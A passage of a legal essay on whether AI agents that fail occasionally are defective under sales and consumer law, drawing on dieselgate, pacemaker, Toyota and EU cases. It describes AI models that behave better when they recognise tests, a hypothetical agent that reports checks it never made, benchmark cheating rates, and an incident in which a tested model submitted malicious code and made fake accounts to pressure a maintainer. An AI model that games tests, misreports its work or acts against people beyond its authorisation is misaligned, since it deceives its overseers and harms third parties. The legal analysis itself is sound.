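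The High Court defined a defeat device narrowly in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). According to the official summary, the device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions system work better during it. A system did not qualify merely because it worked less well on the road. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test.

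Two devices met the definition. Mr Justice Constable (2026) describes both in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling in the same litigation. One, in a Mercedes, controlled the engine's coolant temperature. It operated in the conditions of the official test, with a timer that ran for slightly longer than the test lasted. The other, in some Peugeot and Citroën cars, split the main fuel injection in two. Its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but the conditions that activated it coincided with the motorway part of the official test, and in a road test it operated for one second.

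Cockerill inferred the purpose of these devices largely from how they worked. In Mercedes's case she also considered that its engineering expert had no credible explanation. The same inference would be weaker for an AI model. Someone at Mercedes had to choose the length of the timer, whereas a model may have learned during training to behave better under test, for example because training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

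The claimants also argued that any prohibited device automatically breached the contract of sale. Cockerill disagreed. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that a court must consider all the circumstances before deciding whether a car is of satisfactory quality. The contract claims need fuller evidence at a later hearing. English courts have ruled on what a defeat device is, but not on whether having one makes a car unsatisfactory.

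English judges were already more flexible about illegal features than the EU Court. In *Bramhill v Edwards* (2004), the buyers of an imported American motorhome complained that it was two inches wider than the legal limit. The authorities generally did not enforce the limit against such vehicles and many people drove them, so the Court of Appeal held that the buyers had not shown that the motorhome was unsatisfactory. A judge following that approach would ask how much the defeat device would trouble a reasonable buyer. That might help Mercedes, because Cockerill also found that its device did not make the emissions system less effective, as Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports.

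Leigh Day announced in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that the claimants' lawyers would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. Cockerill had declined to follow the broader definition of a defeat device that the EU Court adopted in another case decided on the same day as DS. The NFDA, the trade body for franchised car dealers, has warned its members that the judgment does not stop buyers from suing dealers directly under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*.

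Constable decided in August that a compensation trial due to start in October should go ahead against Mercedes but not the other lead manufacturers. The owners say their cars were worth less on the day they bought them. The manufacturers reply that software updates removed any device, and the owners had full use of the cars anyway. According to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*, Mercedes told the court that drivers had suffered no loss.

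An AI supplier that improves a hosted model after a complaint would make a similar argument. The owners' approach would help the supplier's customers, because a later update does not change what the product was worth when they bought it. It would help monthly subscribers much less, because they could claim only for the months before the update.

### Models that recognise evaluations

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. The best model's score was equivalent to picking out the test from a pair, one test and one real use, 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model built into an office's own software might be better or worse at telling them apart,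 depending on how closely the office's trial resembles its daily work.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it sometimes does. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In one model, the rate of covert actions under test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

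The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, faced a related problem after one of its tests went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had given the AI agents in the test access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

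Researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often called such an attack harmful when the researchers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to describe the scenario as a test.

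The newer models may be safer, as a supplier would argue from their results, but one would also expect those results if the models held back because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 is a poor match for Volkswagen's software because it behaved badly in a test and did not improve when the researchers told it that the target was real.

The same doubt applies when a test finds no fault. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by the four models tested. A buyer could reasonably take some comfort from this, but less if the models could tell the study from ordinary work. No court has yet decided what such evidence proves about a product's quality. A judge would probably want to know whether a model's behaviour changed, since a model's remark that a task looks like a test is not itself a defect.

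### What an examination ought to reveal

Under section 14(2C) of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, the British promise of satisfactory quality does not cover defects that the buyer's own examination before the contract "ought to reveal". This exception does not apply to a buyer who does not examine the goods.

The older wording could be harsh on buyers. In *Thornett & Fehr v Beers* (1919), buyers who were short of time looked only at the outside of some barrels of glue, and they lost because a proper examination would have shown that the glue was bad. The present wording refers to the examination the buyer actually made, so a glance at the barrels should count against a buyer only for faults that a glance would reveal. American law is less generous to a buyer who refuses a seller's demand to examine the goods. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, that buyer loses the implied warranties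 for defects that an examination ought to have revealed.

Suppose the firm in the invoice example tries the agent on 600 past invoices before it signs the contract. If the agent misreads one date in ten, the firm ought to notice and cannot complain later that these errors make the agent unsatisfactory. A trial of that size would probably include a false report too, if the agent behaved as it does in live use.

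Now suppose the agent recognises nine in ten trial invoices as part of a trial and always makes its checks on those. The rate of false reports in the trial falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, and the chance that the trial includes at least one falls from about 95% to about 26%. If the agent recognises every trial invoice, the trial will include no false reports, however many invoices it uses. The supplier could hardly argue that the firm's examination ought to have revealed behaviour that did not occur during it. The supplier would have a better argument if the trial did include a false report and the firm had a log that contradicted that report.

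Consumers who use a free trial face a stricter rule. Under section 34 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a consumer who has examined a trial version of digital content cannot complain of a defect that a reasonable examination would have revealed. If a chatbot counts as digital content, a subscriber who saw it invent sources throughout a free month would struggle to complain about that later. The rule should not cover anything the chatbot did only after the trial ended.

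The examination exception applies to the British promise of satisfactory quality but not to fitness for a particular purpose. A trial may still weaken a fitness claim by showing that the buyer relied on its own judgment, as Southwark's demonstrations did. The firm's best answer is that it relied partly on the supplier, as the buyer did in the mink feed case. The firm used the trial to judge speed and accuracy, but relied on the supplier for how the agent would behave when nobody was testing it.

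### Acceptance tests after the contract

Most acceptance tests take place after the parties sign the contract, so the examination exception does not apply to them. Their effect depends on the contract and on the separate rules about accepting goods. In Britain, a business buyer who has had a reasonable chance to examine the goods and tells the seller that it accepts them loses the right to reject them, but can still claim damages. Section 2-608 of the American code lets a buyer withdraw its acceptance if the defect was difficult to discover and substantially reduces the value of the goods to that buyer. So without a special contract term, a successful test limits the buyer's remedies for a defect but does not prove that the goods have no defects.

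A supplier may therefore ask for a term that makes a signed acceptance certificate final. The term is meant to let the supplier rely on the customer's test in a way that DS's dealer could not rely on the KBA's approval. Unlike DS, who never agreed to treat the approval as final, a customer that signs such a term has agreed to treat the certificate that way. The customer could still argue that the certificate covers only the behaviour it tested. If the law on exclusion clauses applies, the supplier would also have to show that the term was reasonable, which would be difficult if it knew that the test was unreliable.

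The firm might also have a claim for misrepresentation if the supplier's own research showed that the agent recognises trials and reports more honestly in them, and the supplier recommended a trial without mentioning this. Disclosing the research would put the supplier in a better position, but a warning that the agent can sometimes recognise a test probably does not count as pointing out that the agent reports checks it never made.

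The supplier can also argue that most products do better in tests than in daily use. Cars use more fuel on real roads than in a laboratory, and an agent will make fewer mistakes on a neat set of sample invoices than on the ones a business receives. But while an untidy invoice may prevent the agent from completing a check, it doesn't justify reporting that the check was completed.

The firm could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing to accept the agent only after a month of live use, during which it compares the agent's reports with the logs. A month is long enough for about twenty false reports, and because the invoices would be real, the agent would have no artificial test to recognise.

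## Medtel v Courtney and a risk of failure as the defect

For about one invoice in 200, the invoice agent reports a check it never made, so it will almost certainly do its job on any given invoice. Its supplier can fairly ask how a product can be defective because of something it rarely does. In 2003 an Australian appeal court faced much the same question about a heart pacemaker.

### A pacemaker that never failed

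Kevin Courtney received his pacemaker in July 1999. Eleven months later the Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, issued a hazard alert about four models that Medtel distributed. The batteries in some of them were running down early, and a pacemaker with a flat battery stops sending impulses to the heart. Courtney had his removed on medical advice in September 2000.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Medtel Pty Limited v Courtney* (2003) describes the fault. The American manufacturer had used a solder, supplied on yellow spools, that left a white residue which could trap charged particles. With a trace of moisture and the battery's voltage, these particles allowed tiny branches of lead to grow across a 1.27 mm gap and short-circuit the battery. The alert covered 1,048 pacemakers in Australia, and the manufacturer found this lead growth in 58 of them, or 5.5%. The trial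 judge, Justice Sackville, treated this as a minimum because only 581 had come back to the manufacturer.

Courtney's own pacemaker had passed all ten tests. Sackville found that it had always worked normally and would not have run down early if it had stayed in place. He still held that it was neither of merchantable quality nor reasonably fit for its purpose. He awarded Courtney A$9,988.20 plus interest, and Medtel lost its appeal.

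The *Trade Practices Act 1974* required goods to be as fit for their common purposes as it was reasonable to expect, a test much like the one Britain used before 1995. Every pacemaker carries some risk of failing early, and Courtney's lawyers conceded that this ordinary risk was not a defect. But the yellow solder had increased that risk. Sackville called the increase a "superadded risk" and held that a reasonable patient would not expect a pacemaker to have it.

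Justice Moore agreed. In his view, the court had to assess the pacemaker's condition on the day Courtney received it, when there was a real prospect that it would fail early. Its later good record was evidence of that condition but was not conclusive. Justice Branson added that the statute dealt with quality and loss separately, so whether the pacemaker eventually failed affected what Courtney had lost but not whether it had been good enough when he received it. His loss was the operation, and Medtel accepted that it had to pay for that if the pacemaker was unmerchantable.

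On this reasoning, the firm with the invoice agent does not have to wait until it pays a forged invoice to say the agent is defective. The agent tended to report false checks from the start, so it was defective from the start if that tendency is greater than a reasonable buyer would expect.

### Yoghurt and statistics

Medtel's barrister, Bret Walker, tried to defeat this reasoning with an example about yoghurt. A grocer buys a case of 100 cartons, three of which contain arsenic but look like the rest. Walker accepted that the case was unmerchantable, because the grocer could not know which cartons to throw away. But he thought it absurd to say the same of a single carton that a customer had eaten without harm.

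Branson did not find it absurd. A customer who heard about the arsenic before eating the yoghurt would throw it away, and one who heard long afterwards would be relieved but angry. In her view, neither had bought a carton as fit to eat as a customer could reasonably expect.

The firm with the invoice agent has a good argument even on Walker's view, because it is in the grocer's position. It receives 4,000 reports a month, about twenty of which are false, and they all look alike. Unless it has a reliable log, it would have to repeat all 4,000 checks to find the twenty. The fault therefore reduces the value of the true reports as well.

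Branson set a limit that AI suppliers are likely to cite. She thought it wrong to attribute a quality to one pacemaker merely from statistics about the group it came from. If 2% of a type fail early, we cannot infer anything about the quality of a particular pacemaker from that figure alone. Courtney won because his own pacemaker contained the solder that raised its risk.

Nobody can point to a part of a language model like the solder in *Medtel*, but the objection is weaker for software. A 2% failure rate among pacemakers may mean that two in every hundred are bad and the rest are sound. Copies of a model are identical, so when a tester runs one copy 10,000 times and counts the false reports, the result describes the model that every customer has. The rate may still vary with each customer's data and instructions, so a rate measured on one firm's invoices is only a rough guide to the rate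 on another's.

Whether a single failure proves a defect is less clear. Sackville thought that even an owner whose pacemaker had failed early would have to show that it contained yellow solder and rule out an unrelated cause. On appeal, Medtel seemed to accept that any pacemaker that failed early was unmerchantable, but nobody had pleaded the case that way and the judges did not need to decide the question. A buyer of an AI system with one false report and no evidence of a pattern would be relying on that undecided point.

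Evidence of a raised risk also does not prove what caused a particular loss. In 2010 another Australian judge held that the arthritis drug Vioxx was unmerchantable, because a consumer would not expect a painkiller to double the risk of a heart attack. He awarded a patient named Peterson A$287,000, according to Mondaq's *Vioxx appeal in Full Federal Court successful*. The Full Federal Court overturned the award, partly because Peterson had other risk factors and could not prove that the drug had caused his heart attack. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, about half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway. A firm that pays a forged invoice may have an easier task, since a log can show whether the agent made the check before that payment.

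### Toyota's filters

Courtney's pacemaker came from a faulty batch. An AI model's tendencies are more like a design fault, which every copy shares. The leading Australian case on that kind of fault concerns Toyota. Between October 2015 and April 2020, buyers in Australia received 264,170 Toyota vehicles with a diesel particulate filter, a device that traps soot and must periodically burn it off. If an owner regularly drove at about 100 km/h, deposits could stop the filter from cleaning itself. The vehicle might then give off thick white smoke, use more fuel, display repeated warnings and need extra workshop visits. The fault was partly mechanical and partly in the control software.

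Many owners never had these problems, but the trial judge, Justice Lee, held that all the vehicles were defective because they shared a design that made them prone to the problems under ordinary motorway driving. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia upheld that finding on appeal in *Toyota Motor Corporation Australia Limited v Williams* (2023).

Toyota had argued that the court should look at each buyer separately. A company buying its 500th vehicle, for example, might not care about the filter if the first 499 had given it no trouble. The judges replied that the test under the Australian Consumer Law is what a reasonable consumer would accept if that consumer knew about the hidden defect. Buyers' different attitudes could not make two identical vehicles differ in quality. If the same approach applied to an AI agent, a customer who had never noticed a false report would have the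 same defective product as one who had found dozens.

Toyota also argued that the defect was in the filter system, not the vehicle. The judges rejected this because the filter was an inherent part of the vehicle, and nearly every complicated product would escape the law if a faulty component did not count as a defect in the product. The argument would also fail for a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model and claims that only the model is defective. However, the judges accepted that a defect in a minor component may be too slight to make the whole product unacceptable.

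In *Williams v Toyota Motor Corporation Australia Limited* (2024), Toyota did not challenge the finding of defect before the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. The majority still took some care to identify the defect as the design of the filter system and related faults, rather than the mere propensity to cause trouble, just as the defect in *Medtel* was the solder. An AI buyer therefore has a stronger case if it describes what the agent does wrong, for example that it reports a bank check as complete whenever the firm's database is slow to respond, than if it only gives a percentage.

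### What the risk takes off the price

If a product has a tendency to fail but has not failed yet, the buyer's loss is having paid too much for it. The judges in *Toyota* disagreed about how to measure that loss, mainly because Toyota had developed a free and effective repair by May 2020.

Lee ignored the repair because nobody could have known about it when the vehicles were sold, and put the loss at 17.5% of the average price. The three appeal judges started from 10% and would have reduced it further, to compensate owners only for the part of the vehicle's life before the repair became available. Suppose a buyer paid A$50,000 for a vehicle with a fifteen-year life, four years before the repair became available. Lee's approach gives A$8,750. The appeal judges' approach gives 10% of the price multiplied by 4/15, or about A$1,333.

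The High Court of Australia rejected both methods. A judge must value the vehicle on the day of supply, but use everything known about the defect by the time of the trial, including how, when and at what cost it could be repaired. In effect, the judge asks how much less a buyer in 2016 would have paid if they had known that the vehicle might pour out smoke and that no effective repair would arrive for over four years.

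This also settled, for Australia, a disagreement from the case of the poisoned pheasants. Lord Pearce had imagined goods with a hidden poison and a cheap antidote that scientists discover two years after delivery. He would have ignored the antidote, and Branson followed him in *Medtel*. The High Court would take into account both the antidote and the two years before it was discovered.

Suppliers of hosted AI could benefit from that ruling, because they can update a model for every customer at once. The judges suggested that a free, convenient and quick repair might mean that some goods were acceptable all along, though probably not a pacemaker. A supplier that fixed the false reports within a fortnight could fairly argue that the fault reduced the agent's value only slightly. That argument is much weaker if the supplier needs a year, or cannot tell whether retraining has removed the fault.

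The High Court also gave the example of two cars with the same design fault, which creates a 50% risk that the brakes will fail within five years. Only one car's brakes fail. Both owners recover the same amount for the reduced value of their cars, because they bought the same risk. The owner whose brakes failed can also claim for losses from the failure, after a deduction so that the manufacturer does not pay for the same risk twice. If two firms had the same invoice agent and only one had paid a forger, their claims could be worked out in the same way.

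The High Court sent the Toyota case back to Lee to reassess the loss. The case then settled for A$750 million, and Lee approved the settlement in November 2026. Neilson (2026) calls it a record in *Record Toyota settlement comes with fresh warning over class action deeds*. The settlement is worth roughly A$2,800 for each of the 264,170 vehicles before deductions. Individual payments remain uncertain while the deductions, the owners' eligibility and the litigation funder's commission are worked out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Court Approves Toyota's A$750M Diesel Filter Settlement* (2026).

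### Pacemakers in the European Union

The EU Court of Justice went further than *Medtel* in *Boston Scientific* (2015), which also concerned implanted heart devices. The manufacturer had warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and let the battery run down early. German health insurers sued for the cost of the devices and operations but had not shown that the pacemakers the surgeons removed had the fault.

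The Court held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective because of its "abnormal potential for damage", without proof that the individual device is faulty. Patients depend on these devices and are entitled to expect a very high level of safety. The cost of replacing a device counts as damage if the operation is necessary to remove the danger.

Branson had required something in Courtney's own pacemaker that raised its risk, whereas the EU Court accepted that belonging to the suspect group was enough. The difference matters less for AI, since all copies of a model have the same weights. A greater limit on *Boston Scientific* is that the court was interpreting the Product Liability Directive, which concerns safety, and relied on the danger to vulnerable patients. The decision might help someone injured by an AI system that controls a medical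 device, but it would not help a firm that lost money on an invoice, because the directive does not cover purely financial business losses. The directive's replacement, which expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, does not cover them either.

### American courts and the missing malfunction

Many American courts would have been less sympathetic to Courtney. In *American Suzuki v Superior Court* (1995), owners in a proposed class complained that the Suzuki Samurai rolled over too easily, though they had not had a rollover themselves. The California Court of Appeal held that the implied warranty of merchantability guarantees only a minimum level of quality, which a car fails to meet if a defect is so basic that the car cannot provide transportation. Only a small proportion of Samurais had rolled over, and the rest had done what their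 owners bought them to do. Similarly, in *Briehl v General Motors* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected claims by owners who said their anti-lock brakes were dangerous but whose own brakes had not malfunctioned.

In *Hicks v Kaufman and Broad* (2001), a builder had used plastic fibres instead of steel mesh in the concrete foundations of its houses, and the owners said this would make the foundations crack. The California court held that owners whose foundations had not yet cracked could still claim if they proved an inherent defect that was "substantially certain" to cause a malfunction during the product's useful life. It distinguished cars, which are usually scrapped within a limited number of years. If a defect has not appeared by then, the owner has had the use of a working car.

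A pacemaker with a 5.5% risk of failing early would not meet the *Hicks* test. An AI agent with a much smaller risk of failure on each task might meet it, because it repeats the task so often. The invoice agent is practically certain to produce a false report within its first month. The supplier's best answer, from *American Suzuki*, is that one bad report is not a malfunction of the whole product, any more than one failed start makes a car unfit to drive. A court would then have to decide whether honest reporting is part of the agent's minimum quality, which it very likely is for an agent sold to check invoices.

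The closest American disputes so far concern automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and stop the car. Owners of several makes have complained that it sometimes brakes hard when the road is clear. Like an AI agent, such a system works most of the time and fails in ways the driver can't predict. In a case against Nissan, a trial judge allowed owners in ten states to sue as groups, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in November 2024. One difficulty was that Nissan had changed the software over time, so the cars might not all have had the same defect. The appeals court did not decide whether random braking makes a car unmerchantable. AI suppliers change their models more often than carmakers change their braking systems, so their customers could face the same difficulty if they try to sue as a group.

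Tesla owners in Australia have a claim about "phantom braking", battery range and self-driving features, and *Medtel* and *Toyota* would help them. Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025), as revised in August 2026, reports that the parties were still exchanging documents.

### How a small rate adds up

A failure rate that sounds low for one task can be high for a month's work. If an agent has a chance *p* of failing at each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is

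P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every task succeeds. With *p* at 0.8%, it is 0.992^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is about 15% over 20 tasks and 80% over 200.

The figure of 0.8% comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8% of its runs. The scenarios don't represent ordinary use, so these rates don't show how likely a model is to cheat on a customer's next invoice. The table only illustrates what such rates would mean if they applied to each task.

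| Model | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios | Chance of at least one instance in 20 tasks | Tasks needed for at least an even chance of one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | 1 |

The formula assumes that one failure makes the next no more or less likely, but real failures often come in clusters. Suppose an agent works in sessions of 20 tasks, and in 0.8% of sessions something early on leads it to cheat on every task. The average failure rate is still 0.8%, so the customer should still expect 1.6 failures per 200 tasks. But 200 tasks make up only ten sessions, so the chance of at least one failure falls from 80% to about 8%, although a bad session spoils all 20 of its tasks.

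Failures may also cluster by customer. If half of an agent's customers have data that never triggers the fault, and the other half see it in 1.6% of tasks, the average is again 0.8%. Over 200 tasks, a customer in the first group will see no failures, while one in the second has a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Branson's warning about statistics applies because the average describes neither group. A buyer who relies on a published rate should be ready to show that its own tasks resemble those in the test.

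This does not change the legal test, but it does affect what a reasonable buyer would expect. A person who pays for an agent to do thousands of tasks cares how many will go wrong, and a supplier that mentions only the failure rate per task may leave the buyer too optimistic.

### Which comparison sets the acceptable rate

A supplier sued over a failure rate will argue that every model errs. *Medtel* partly supports this argument, given the concession that the ordinary risk of failure was not a defect. But the defence covers only the ordinary risk, and a court needs a comparator to decide what risk is ordinary.

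In *Medtel*, the court compared the pacemaker with other pacemakers. Sackville had little evidence of their exact failure rate, but found it enough that the yellow solder made the risk substantially greater. The manufacturer's own vice president agreed that it would not have been sensible to sell pacemakers with a known and specific extra risk, and a heart specialist testified that he would not have implanted them. The equivalent for AI is a comparison with rival models on sale at the same time. In Gray Swan's results, the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the supplier with the highest rate would find it hard to describe that rate as ordinary.

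Comparing an agent with its rivals has problems, though. Branson pointed out that people expect less of a cheap product than of an expensive one of the same kind, so a model that costs a tenth as much as the leader need not match it. The best model also changes every few months, and an agent does not become defective because somebody releases a better one after the sale. And if all the available models are bad, the comparison may excuse them all, as the trade's tolerance excused contaminated groundnuts.

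The supplier may prefer a comparison with the person who used to do the work. If a clerk forgets one bank check in 100, an agent that skips one in 200 looks like an improvement. That comparison is a natural way to decide whether to buy an agent, but sales law normally judges a product against what people expect of such products. The errors may also differ in kind. In some medical studies, AI has raised more false alarms than doctors but missed fewer cases of disease, so a single error rate can't show which is better. A clerk who forgot a check would probably leave the box blank, whereas the agent reports that it made the check. Most employers would take the false report much more seriously.

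The supplier's statements about the product are often the most practical standard. The Australian Consumer Law requires a court to consider the manufacturer's statements, and Lee found that Toyota had marketed its vehicles as reliable and suitable for all normal conditions in Australia. An AI supplier that promises 99.9% accuracy has largely set its own standard. The same rule can protect a candid supplier. A buyer who is told before the sale that the agent reports a false check about once in 200 invoices can hardly complain about that rate later.

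Economists who study product liability would instead ask who could have reduced the harm most cheaply. On that approach, a manufacturer should pay for a manufacturing fault even if it was not careless, because the user can do nothing about it. For a design fault, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Most AI failures are design faults in this sense, since copying software rarely introduces errors. Some legal scholars would therefore judge an AI system by its average performance rather than by a single failure, which allows for an acceptable failure rate.

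This analysis has the advantage of not depending on what the public believes about AI, which may be far too optimistic. It also takes account of what the user could do. A firm that can easily compare every report with a log is better placed to prevent a loss than one whose supplier keeps the logs to itself. But the analysis was developed mainly for accidents and injuries. An English court applying the promise of satisfactory quality could consider a safer alternative as one of the relevant circumstances, but the buyer would not have to prove that one existed.

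The seriousness of a failure matters as well as its frequency. A 5.5% chance of failure is acceptable when the result is a dull film recommendation from a video service, but intolerable when it is a flat battery in a pacemaker. One way to account for both is to multiply the probability of a failure by the loss it would cause.

This calculation can favour the supplier. Suppose one in 2,000 of the firm's invoices is forged, so it receives two forgeries a month, and each would cost it £30,000. If the agent randomly skips one check in 200, a forgery gets through about once every eight years, at an average cost of £300 a month. A firm that saves £3,000 a month in wages might think that worthwhile, and a court might find the agent satisfactory if the buyer had wanted it only to save money.

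But the result depends on the failures being random. The agent may be more likely to skip the check on invoices with unusual or hard-to-match bank details, which are also the most likely to be forged. If it skips the check on one forged invoice in ten, the average loss rises to £6,000 a month, even though the agent's overall rate of false reports hardly changes.

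## The EU Digital Content Directive and who must prove the defect

A firm that believes its invoice agent skips one check in 200 has to prove its case to a judge. In an ordinary sales dispute the buyer bears the burden of proof, so it loses on any issue the evidence does not settle. An English buyer has to show that the product fell below the promised standard, that it did so when the seller supplied it, and that this caused the loss. Each point has to be more likely true than not. Section 2-607(4) of the US Uniform Commercial Code also requires the buyer to prove any breach in goods it has accepted. Under section 2-607(3), a buyer loses every remedy if it does not notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have done, so a firm that reads its logs only once a year risks losing its claim.

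Buyers of machines often struggle to prove that a fault was present at supply, because machines wear out and owners misuse them. Courts let buyers rely on a later failure as evidence of an earlier fault. In *Crowther v Shannon Motor Co* (1975), the engine of a second-hand Jaguar seized after three weeks and about 2,300 miles, and the Court of Appeal treated this as evidence that the car had not been reasonably fit on the day of the sale.

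Software doesn't wear out. If a firm runs an unchanged model on its own computers, gives it the same kind of work throughout, and finds a false report in the ninth month, the model almost certainly had the same tendency in the first. It is harder to tell when a fault in a hosted model began, because the supplier can change the model at any time, and a fault that appears in the ninth month may have been introduced in the eighth.

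### What a trader owes a European consumer

Consumers in the European Union have more help proving a defect. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually known as the Digital Content Directive, has governed consumer contracts for digital content and digital services since January 2022. A digital service is one that lets a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form, and this definition fits a chatbot well. The directive excludes services that a trader merely delivers in digital form, such as an accountant's emailed report. Because it protects digital content and digital services equally, it avoids most of the British argument about which of the two a chatbot supplies.

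The directive also covers many free products. It applies where a consumer provides personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or meet its legal duties. A free chatbot whose maker also uses personal conversations for advertising would probably qualify. The directive excludes financial services and healthcare. A robot or other machine sold with its software comes under a separate directive on goods instead.

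These rules don't cover business buyers, so the firm with the invoice agent has to rely on ordinary contract law. But suppose the buyer is a woman in Ghent who pays €20 a month for an AI assistant to handle her household paperwork. In March she asks it to cancel her gym membership. It tells her it has, but it never contacted the gym, and she has to pay another €480.

Article 7 sets out the directive's "subjective requirements", which depend on the particular contract. The service must match its description and have the functions the contract requires. It must also suit any particular purpose the consumer made known before the contract was concluded, but only if the trader "has given acceptance" of that purpose. This condition is harder for consumers to meet than the British rule, which requires only that the seller know the purpose. Someone who signs up on a website rarely has a chance to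 describe a purpose or have it accepted.

She would probably do better with the objective requirements in Article 8, which apply whatever the contract contains, unless she separately agreed to a specific departure from them. The service must be fit for the normal uses of services of its type, and have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Public statements count, including those of companies further up the supply chain. If a model's developer advertises that it reliably completes tasks, a company that builds an assistant on the model may have to match that claim. The assistant company is not bound by the statement if it shows that it could not reasonably have known about it, that the statement had been corrected in time, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase.

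Article 8 also requires the service to match any trial version. In Britain a trial can weaken the consumer's claim, but in the EU it sets a minimum standard for the paid service. If an assistant detected that its free trial was a test and reported honestly during the trial, the paying customer could demand the same honesty from the paid service.

### When the trader has to prove conformity

Article 12 moves part of the burden of proof to the trader. For something supplied once, such as a downloaded model, the trader must prove that it conformed at the time of supply if a fault becomes apparent within a year. For a continuous service, such as a subscription, the trader must prove that it conformed during the contract period if a fault becomes apparent in that period.

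British consumers have a weaker version of this presumption under section 42 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*. Digital content that fails to conform at any time in its first six months is presumed not to have conformed when it was supplied, unless the trader proves otherwise or the presumption is incompatible with the nature of the content or the fault. The presumption supports claims for repair, replacement or a price reduction, but not for damages. It would not apply if a court classified a chatbot as a service.

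According to its preamble, the directive reverses the burden of proof only on when the fault began, so the consumer must still provide evidence that the service does not conform. The EU Court of Justice explained a similar rule for goods in *Faber* (2015). A Dutch woman's second-hand car caught fire four months after she bought it, and a scrap dealer destroyed the wreck before any expert could examine it. The Court held that she had to prove that the car did not conform and that this had become apparent within six months, but not what had caused the fault. A consumer whose supplier has withdrawn the model she used is in much the same position. She can no longer have it examined, but she does not have to explain why it produced a false report.

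With AI, though, the parties may disagree about whether there was any lack of conformity. The woman in Ghent can prove one false report with a screenshot and a letter from the gym. She would argue that this is enough, and that the trader must now prove that its service conformed. The trader would reply that the standard is normal performance, that all assistants make mistakes, and that one mistake does not show that its assistant makes abnormally many. On that view, she has to prove a failure rate, and a single screenshot is not enough to do that.

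The directive does not clearly settle this. Her argument seems better if the trader said the assistant could cancel contracts, because the contract then required it to be able to cancel the gym membership, and it did not do so. The trader's argument is stronger where the complaint is about a clumsy letter or a doubtful summary, since the quality of such work varies anyway.

The consumer must help find out whether the cause lay in her own digital environment, meaning her devices, software and network connection, but only through the least intrusive technical means available. The trader could ask which browser she used and whether it blocked the gym's website, but it could hardly demand a copy of her whole mailbox. If she refuses to help, and the trader had clearly told her about this duty before the contract, the burden of proof returns to her.

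Even if she wins on conformity, she may recover little. She can ask the trader to put the service right and, if that fails or the fault is serious enough, claim a price reduction or end the contract. If the fault made the assistant worth a quarter less for six months, the reduction would be €30. The directive leaves it to national law whether she can recover the €480 as damages, and Article 12 does not relieve her of proving that the false report caused that loss.

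The burden of proof falls on the trader that made the contract, even if another company trained the model and holds the records. A small company selling the assistant may have no way to prove that the model behaved normally in March. The directive lets the company claim against whoever was responsible further up the supply chain, but national law sets the details, and the company's contract with the developer may allow it to recover little. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

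### What "at supply" means for a model that changes

British and American sales law judges a product on the day of supply. That makes sense for a pacemaker, but the supplier of a hosted model may replace it several times a year without telling anyone. A subscriber pays for each month's use, so the sensible reading is that the supplier supplies the service again every time the system handles a request. If supply happened only once, when the customer opened the account, the supplier could provide an excellent model in January and a poor one in February without any breach, which a court is unlikely to accept.

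The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* partly supports this reading. If the contract lets a trader modify digital content, section 40 applies the promises of quality and fitness to the modified version. But the section treats a claim about that version as arising on the date of the original supply, so the time limit for suing starts before the fault exists.

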